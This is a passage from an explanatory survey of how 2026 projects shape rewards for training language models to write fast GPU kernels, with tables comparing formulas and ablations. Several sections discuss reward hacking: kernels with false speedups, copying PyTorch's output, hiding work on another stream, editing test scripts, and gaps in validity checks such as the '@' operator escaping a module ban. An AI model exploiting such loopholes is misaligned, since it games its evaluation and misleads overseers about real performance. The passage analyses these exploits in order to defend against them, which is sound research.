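Dr. Kernel's profiling term added a new measurement to the reward. Other projects in 2026 still rewarded speedup but changed how they scored it. Some replaced the speedup ratio with a few fixed reward levels, some took its logarithm, and several brought back partial credit for code that doesn't work yet.

### Speedup depends on the task as well as the code

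*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that raw speedup is a poor measure of code quality because some tasks are much easier to speed up than others. On KernelBench's diagonal matrix task, any kernel that skips the zeros runs many times faster than the reference. On an ordinary large matrix multiplication, PyTorch calls an NVIDIA library that experts have tuned for years, so a 1.1x speedup would be a real achievement. A reward based on raw speedup would still score the easy kernel far higher.

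How much this distorts training depends on the algorithm. CUDA Agent, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which compares the actual reward with the prediction of a second model, the critic. Suppose a model's kernels reach speedups of 10 and 50 equally often on one task, and 0.9 and 1.1 equally often on another. If the critic predicts the averages, 30 and 1, the better kernel beats the prediction by 20 on the first task and by 0.1 on the second, so the first, easier task has 200 times the influence.

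Standard GRPO would divide each task's rewards by their standard deviation, giving the better kernel an advantage of 1 on both tasks. This weakens the argument against Kevin and CUDA-L1, although Dai and colleagues say both have this problem. The argument applies more to methods that skip the division, such as TritonRL and Dr. Kernel, but those two cap the speedup.

### CUDA Agent pays for three milestones

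CUDA Agent's reward has only four possible values:

$$R = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{correct, and beats both PyTorch and torch.compile} \\ 2 & \text{correct, and beats PyTorch only} \\ 1 & \text{correct, but doesn't beat PyTorch} \\ -1 & \text{incorrect} \end{cases}$$

To beat a baseline, a kernel has to cut its runtime by more than 5%, which means a speedup above about 1.053. (A kernel that beats torch.compile but not ordinary PyTorch also gets 1, which can happen because compiling occasionally makes a program slower.)

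In the example above, both kernels for the diagonal task would earn 3, so the easy task stops influencing the model once its kernels are all fast enough to earn that reward. On the matrix multiplication, the slower kernel earns 1 and the faster one 2 or 3.

The 5% margin also keeps a copy of PyTorch from getting the extra reward through measurement noise. A copy that gets past the validity check would earn a reward of 1, the same as a genuine kernel that runs at half PyTorch's speed. A program that replaces only the trivial steps could still earn 2 with a speedup of 1.06, but 3 would be harder to reach because torch.compile fuses many of those steps itself.

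To test the design, Dai and colleagues trained another version with raw speedup over torch.compile as the reward and −1 for incorrect kernels. All the models in this table worked as agents, with up to 200 turns to write, test and time their code on KernelBench's 250 tasks:

| Model | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Faster than torch.compile | Geometric mean speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
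| Seed1.6, the base model | 74.0% | 43.6% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
| Trained with raw speedup | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Trained with the four levels | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no kernel training | 95.2% | 90.4% | 66.4% | 1.46 |

The two rewards gave similar correctness but very different speed. With raw speedup, 62% of the correct kernels beat torch.compile, compared with 98% with the four levels. Some of this gap is expected, because the four levels reward almost exactly what the fourth column measures. The last column is more convincing, because the four-level reward gives no extra reward for raising a speedup from 1.1 to 2, yet the model still produced much faster kernels.

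The experiment also changed more than the shape of the reward. The raw version used only torch.compile as its baseline, while the levels also reward beating ordinary PyTorch, which gives a weaker model an easier first target. The raw version also had no cap, so the comparison doesn't test whether capping it at 2 or 3 would have done as well. The result fits the team's explanation that outliers and easy tasks dominate training under raw speedup, but a breakdown by task would be better evidence.

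### CUDA Agent's other protections against hacking

Capping the reward at 3 limits what an exploit can earn. To prevent exploits, the team also used file permissions to stop the agent from changing the scripts that test and time its code. This matters more for an agent with a command line than for a model that only returns a kernel. The agent has no web search, so it can't look up solutions.

The harness blocks calls to torch.nn.functional while the program runs. Unlike Kevin's search for banned words, this check detects only what the program calls. As the paper describes it, the ban covers only that module, so a program can still use PyTorch in other ways, such as through the @ operator.

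The correctness test uses five random inputs, as in KernelBench. The timer waits for all work on the device to finish, which should prevent CUDA-L1's trick of hiding work on another stream.

The team also guarded against exploits when choosing training tasks. A language model combined up to five PyTorch operators into each new task, and filtering left 6,000 tasks. The team dropped any task whose output was constant or nearly the same for different inputs, so a model can't learn to return a constant or an old result. The reference implementation also had to take between 1 and 100 milliseconds, long enough that launch time doesn't dominate. The evaluation covered all 250 KernelBench tasks, probably including the one whose output is always 0, so a few of the large speedups may reflect faults in the benchmark.

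### DRTriton takes the logarithm of speedup

A logarithm also reduces the influence of very large speedups but keeps some reward for every improvement. Guo, Lin and Yang (2026), in *DRTriton*, compared it with several powers of the speedup:

$$r_s = \ln s \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_s = s^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha \in \{0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.75,\ 1\}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the reward is raw speedup. Each version started from the same fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained on programs with a single operation:

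| Speed reward | Correct, Level 1 | Faster than PyTorch, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 42.3% | 18.6% |
| Power 0.25 | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| Power 0.5 | 30.9% | 5.2% |
| Power 0.75 | 30.9% | 2.1% |
| Power 1 | 32.0% | 3.1% |

These percentages all match whole numbers out of 97 programs. If the test had 97 programs, the logarithm beat the 0.25 power by four kernels in each column, which could easily be chance. Its lead over raw speedup was larger: the logarithm produced 18 kernels faster than PyTorch, and raw speedup produced 3. Each result seems to come from one training run of a very small model on single operations, so this is decent evidence against raw speedup in DRTriton's setup and weak evidence for the logarithm over the 0.25 power.

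DRTriton's training algorithm also makes the result hard to apply elsewhere. The algorithm, DRPO, separates correct answers from incorrect ones before it considers speed. It makes the incorrect ones less likely and the correct ones more likely, and gives each correct answer $o$ a share of the positive weight:

$$\omega(o) = \frac{e^{r_s(o)/\lambda}}{\sum_{o'} e^{r_s(o')/\lambda}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

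The sum runs over all correct answers to the task. With the logarithmic reward, $e^{10 \ln s} = s^{10}$, so the weight grows with the tenth power of the speedup. Here is how many times more weight the faster of two correct kernels gets, if $\lambda$ was also 0.1 in the ablation:

| Speedups of the two kernels | Logarithm | Power 0.25 | Power 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1,024 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
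| 1.0 and 1.2 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.2 and 18 | about 6 × 10¹¹ | about 25,000 | about 10⁷³ |

The logarithm distinguishes sharply between slow kernels, which probably helps a weak model whose correct kernels are mostly slower than PyTorch. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.25 power barely distinguishes between them and still came second. The ablation also apparently used only one value of $\lambda$, and a larger value might have suited raw speedup better.

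In the bottom row, a kernel with a false speedup of 18 gets almost all the weight under every formula. Every correct answer has a positive weight, so DRPO doesn't push the model away from the legitimate kernel, but that kernel has almost no influence on training. The logarithm therefore protects less against exploits here than its gentle curve suggests.

DRTriton relies on a validity check to keep such kernels out. It replaces each Triton kernel with one that does nothing and tests whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the program didn't need the kernel. This catches a program that runs a kernel and ignores its result, which Dr. Kernel's launch record would miss. It doesn't catch a kernel that copies PyTorch's finished result, because removing the copy changes the output.

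Guo and colleagues also compared DRPO with GRPO, and DRPO did better on every measure. The GRPO version gave valid answers a reward of $1 + f(s)$ and all other answers 0. If $f$ was the logarithm, as in the team's other experiments, any correct kernel running at less than about 0.37 times PyTorch's speed earned less than a wrong one. A correct kernel with a speedup of 0.3, for example, earned −0.2. Part of DRPO's lead may therefore come from a badly chosen reward for GRPO.

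The full 7-billion-parameter model's headline result depends on a search after training. The search breaks each program into fragments of up to five operations, has the model write a kernel for each one, and keeps the fastest program that replaces one fragment and runs the rest in PyTorch. On KernelBench Level 2, 92% of these programs were faster than PyTorch and 56% were faster than torch.compile. Kevin's harness would have given many of them zero. With the same search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 68% and 42%, so training still made a clear difference.

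### The July 2026 design uses penalties for failed code

Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, combine a logarithm with a cap and with penalties for code that fails. Their system, CUDAPERF, trains Qwen3-32B to translate C or PyTorch programs into CUDA. The part of the reward that comes from running the code is

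$$R_{\text{run}} = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if it doesn't compile} \\ -2(1 - q) & \text{if it passes a share } q < 1 \text{ of the tests} \\ \text{clip}(\log_2 s,\ -0.5,\ 4) - 0.5\,v & \text{if it passes them all} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the kernel's runtimes divided by their mean, so a kernel whose runtime varies by 10% loses 0.05. The team measures $s$ against the original sequential program, which runs on a CPU for the C tasks.

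The limits have a different effect with this baseline than with PyTorch. A speedup of 16 already earns the maximum reward of 4. If a C program takes 1,000 milliseconds, a plain CUDA version might take 50 and an expert's version 10. These speedups of 20 and 100 both earn 4, so the reward doesn't favor the expert's version. This could happen fairly often, since the trained model's geometric mean speedups on two sets of C tasks were 11.0 and 9.0.

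The formula also has no validity term. A program that keeps the original C code and runs it on the CPU would have a speedup of about 1 and earn 0. That is more than any wrong program earns, and more than a correct CUDA kernel that is slower than the CPU.

### Does this partial credit avoid Kevin's problem?

The Kevin team had dropped credit for compiling because it could steer training away from correct, fast kernels. CUDAPERF gives no explicit credit for compiling, but a program that compiles and fails every test gets −2 instead of −3. GRPO uses only the reward differences within a group, so this has the same effect as adding 1 for compiling. If only one program in a group compiles, it therefore gets as large an advantage as a lone correct kernel would.

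The credit also affects training when one of the answers is correct. Suppose eight answers don't compile, seven compile but fail every test, and one is correct and matches the CPU's speed. The correct kernel has an advantage of 3.04, but the seven that fail every test each have an advantage of 0.48, so training reinforces them too.

Scaling the penalty by the tests passed makes the signal more informative, because passing three tests usually takes more real work than compiling. But it can reward guessing. Some of CUDAPERF's C programs come from online programming contests, where the answer is sometimes just "yes" or "no", so a program that always prints "no" might pass half the tests and receive −1.

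A more serious fault is that a wrong kernel can outscore a correct one. A kernel that passes four of five tests gets −0.4, while a correct kernel running at half the CPU's speed gets −0.5, even before the penalty for variable runtimes. Any correct kernel running below about 0.76 times the CPU's speed scores lower than the one that fails a test. Correct kernels could be this slow on small inputs, because copying data to the GPU and launching the kernel can take longer than the calculation. A fixed bonus for correctness would remove the problem.

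CUDAPERF adds a structural reward that doesn't require running the code. The team trained a small neural network to tell fast CUDA programs from slow ones using 11 features, such as the number of threads per block and whether neighbouring threads read neighbouring memory addresses. The network's score counts toward the reward even if the code fails, so a broken program can gain reward if its features resemble those of a fast one.

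In the ablation on C tasks, the structural reward alone raised correctness from the base model's 72% to 75% on the team's own tasks, but lowered it from 86% to 81% on BabelTower, an older benchmark. The reward from running the code alone gave 81% and 87%, and the two together gave 89% and 94%. The structural reward therefore seems to help when added to the reward from running the code, but these experiments don't test the partial credit or the logarithm separately.

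CUDAPERF's KernelBench comparison is much less reliable. Mahmud and colleagues report 93% correctness and a speedup of 6.41 for their model, compared with 82% and 1.10 for Kevin and 56% and 0.53 for untrained Qwen3-32B. The figures for Kevin and the untrained model are identical to those in Kevin's own paper, which used QwQ-32B as the untrained model, a different set of 100 tasks, and 128 attempts per task. This suggests that they didn't come from new tests. CUDA Agent's correctness is 86% in this comparison but 98.8% in its own paper.

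### Two other ways to give partial credit

*MusaCoder*, from June 2026, keeps every wrong kernel well below every correct one. It comes from Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, and trains models to write kernels for its own chips and NVIDIA's. With $q$ again as the share of tests passed, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it fails to run, uses forbidden PyTorch code or has } q = 0 \\ -0.5 + 0.5\,q & \text{if } 0 < q < 1 \\ 1 + \lambda \min(\max(s - 1,\ 0),\ m) & \text{if } q = 1 \text{ and the kernel is valid} \end{cases}$$

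The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight on speed, and $m$ caps how much of the speedup counts. A kernel earns nothing extra just for compiling. One that passes four of five tests gets −0.1, and a correct one gets at least 1, however slow it is.

Partial credit for passing some tests may rarely apply. In Ouyang and colleagues' repeated trials, the kernels that gave wrong values failed every time. If most mistakes are like that, $q$ will nearly always be 0 or 1. When partial credit does apply, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still exaggerate it if no other answer in the group does better.

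MusaCoder takes another approach to groups in which every attempt fails, turning them into repair tasks with the failed code and the error report in the prompt. This gives the model a better chance of writing something correct, so the group can produce a signal without rewarding broken code.

*AMDKernelVault*, from September 2026, openly pays for compiling. Its reward for Triton kernels is

$$R = 0.4\,B + C\left(1 + \min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right)\right)$$

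where $B$ is 1 if the code compiles and the speed term applies only when $s$ is at least 1. A program that compiles but gives wrong output earns 0.4, a correct one at PyTorch's speed earns 1.4, and the reward stops growing at 2.9, when the speedup reaches 4.

The team argues that a small model needs the extra credit for compiling. If 6% of answers are correct and each group contains eight answers, about 61% of groups have no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them under a right-or-wrong reward. The paper reports that credit for compiling raised the share of training with a usable signal from near zero to about 44%. The team considers the exact amount much less important, since training also worked with a credit of 0.2.

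AMDKernelVault also does not divide by the standard deviation, which answers much of the objection to partial credit. If one program in a group of eight compiles and the other seven fail, the one that compiles has an advantage of 0.35. If it were also correct and as fast as PyTorch, its advantage would be 1.23. Standard GRPO would give 2.65 in both cases. Without the division, code that only compiles is still reinforced, but less strongly, which is presumably what a designer means by partial credit.

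The evidence for each part is still limited. The paper compares reward choices mostly by ratings such as "high" and "low", without full results. In the team's tests on TritonBench-G, reinforcement learning raised correctness from 10.3% to 33.2%, but that gain includes the effect of three-turn training. Single-turn training reached 20.1%.

### One group under seven formulas

A successful exploit can make training penalize honest kernels, depending on the shape of the reward. For example, a group might contain a wrong kernel, two honest ones with speedups of 1.0 and 1.2, and an exploit with a false speedup of 18. Under raw speedup, their rewards are 0, 1, 1.2 and 18, with a mean of 5.05 and a standard deviation of 7.49. The kernel at 1.2 then has an advantage of (1.2 − 5.05)/7.49 = −0.51, so training pushes the model away from its best honest kernel.

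The table uses standard GRPO advantages for every formula so that the reward shapes are comparable, even though CUDA Agent uses PPO and AMDKernelVault doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the table, every formula has the same baseline, and the wrong kernel compiles but passes no tests. The CUDA Agent values also rest on the assumption that torch.compile makes the reference 1.25 times as fast, which is close to the ratio in the team's overall results.

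| Reward | Wrong kernel | Honest, 1.0 | Honest, 1.2 | Exploit, 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | −0.67 | −0.54 | −0.51 | 1.73 |
| Raw speedup, standardised and clipped at 1.5 | −0.67 | −0.54 | −0.51 | 1.50 |
| Speedup capped at 2 | −1.47 | −0.07 | 0.21 | 1.33 |
| $1 + \ln s$, DRTriton's GRPO version | −1.05 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 1.65 |
| CUDAPERF's clipped logarithm | −1.18 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 1.58 |
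| CUDA Agent's levels | −1.52 | −0.17 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| AMDKernelVault's squared logarithm | −1.27 | −0.15 | −0.12 | 1.53 |

Only the cap at 2 and CUDA Agent's levels give the kernel at 1.2 a positive advantage. The cap works because it keeps the exploit from raising the group's mean to 1.2 or higher. Any cap below 2.6 would work here, since the mean of 0, 1, 1.2 and 2.6 is 1.2.

CUDA-L1's smoothing clips rewards after standardising them. By then the exploit has already raised the mean and the standard deviation, so the clip reduces only the exploit's own value. If the software then standardises the four values again, the exploit's value returns to 1.73 and the legitimate kernel's stays at −0.51.

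A logarithm reduces the exploit's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. In DRTriton's GRPO version, the exploit still earns a reward of 3.89, compared with 1.18 for the better legitimate kernel. CUDAPERF's cap doesn't help much either, because it doesn't change speedups of 16 or less.

In every row, the exploit still has the largest advantage, so the model will continue to learn it until the harness catches it.

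### What each formula pays a correct kernel

The next table covers the reward formulas from Kevin onwards. Each project measures speedup against its own baseline. CUDAPERF compares its C tasks with a CPU program, and *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* compares its GPT-5 model with TorchInductor. The CUDA Agent row again assumes that torch.compile makes the reference 1.25 times as fast.

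| Project | Wrong output | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| AutoTriton | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CUDA-L1, before smoothing | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 18 |
| TritonRL, reward for the plan | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dr. Kernel, without profiling term | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-5 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
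| CUDA Agent | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| DRTriton, speed reward | separate | −0.69 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 2.89 |
| MusaCoder | −1 to −0.1 | 1 | 1 | $1 + 0.2\lambda$ | $1 + \lambda$ | $1 + \lambda m$ |
| CUDAPERF, from running the code | −2 to −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.26 | 1 | 4 |
| AMDKernelVault | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.43 | 1.78 | 2.90 |

The ranges for wrong output assume five tests. MusaCoder's row assumes $m$ is between 1 and 17, and its harness may reject a speedup of 18 as implausible and give −1. That would stop many timing exploits but could also penalize a correct kernel that uses a much better algorithm.

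Some projects in 2026 still left speed out of the reward. *DICE* (2026) trains diffusion language models, which refine many words of an answer at once instead of writing them in order. Like AutoTriton, it gives a reward of 1 to a correct kernel and 0 to any other.

### What each shape encourages

With fixed levels, a model earns no extra reward for improving a kernel beyond the top threshold. CUDA Agent's instructions tell it to keep working until its kernel is at least 5% faster than torch.compile, yet the finished model's kernels were on average about twice as fast. One likely reason is that a single good optimisation, such as fusing five operations into one kernel, often goes well past the threshold. Aiming higher also makes a slightly slow measurement less likely to lower the reward.

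Reward levels also don't reflect speed gains below the first threshold. CUDA Agent and MusaCoder both give a reward of 1 to kernels at 0.3 and 0.9 times PyTorch's speed. This matters less for a strong model like Seed1.6, which beat PyTorch on 43.6% of tasks before any kernel training. A model like AutoTriton, which usually writes slow kernels, would rarely earn the higher rewards, so it would mostly learn to write correct kernels.

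A logarithm does reward that progress. Going from a quarter of PyTorch's speed to half earns as much as going from matching PyTorch to running twice as fast. This suits a weak model, but a user may not care about the first improvement, since PyTorch would still be the better choice.

AMDKernelVault's squared logarithm gives very little reward for small gains. A speedup of 1.02 adds only 0.0003 to the reward and a speedup of 1.2 adds 0.03, while a speedup of 2 adds 0.38. Dr. Kernel's lazy kernels would therefore get almost no extra reward, and timing noise near PyTorch's speed hardly changes the reward. But a genuine 20% improvement also adds almost nothing, even though it may be the most anyone can get on a well-tuned operation.

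The shape also affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a model can write a safe kernel with a speedup of 1.4 that works 95% of the time, or try an ambitious one with a speedup of 2.5. The ambitious kernel has to work this often to earn the same on average:

| Reward | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| Kevin | 58% |
| AMDKernelVault | 62% |
| TritonRL's reward for the plan | 67% |
| CUDAPERF | 71% |
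| CUDA Agent | 95% |

Under CUDA Agent's reward, both kernels earn 3, so the ambitious one is worth trying only if it is at least as reliable as the other. CUDAPERF's reward also favours the safer kernel, partly because wrong output carries a penalty of 2, while the ambitious kernel's extra speed adds only 0.84.

These figures assume a single attempt. CUDA Agent can try the ambitious version, test it and go back to the safe one if it fails, so a failed experiment uses up some turns but doesn't have to lose the reward. That may be why such a cautious-looking reward still produced fast kernels, and it's a reason to doubt that the same four levels would work as well for a model with only one try.
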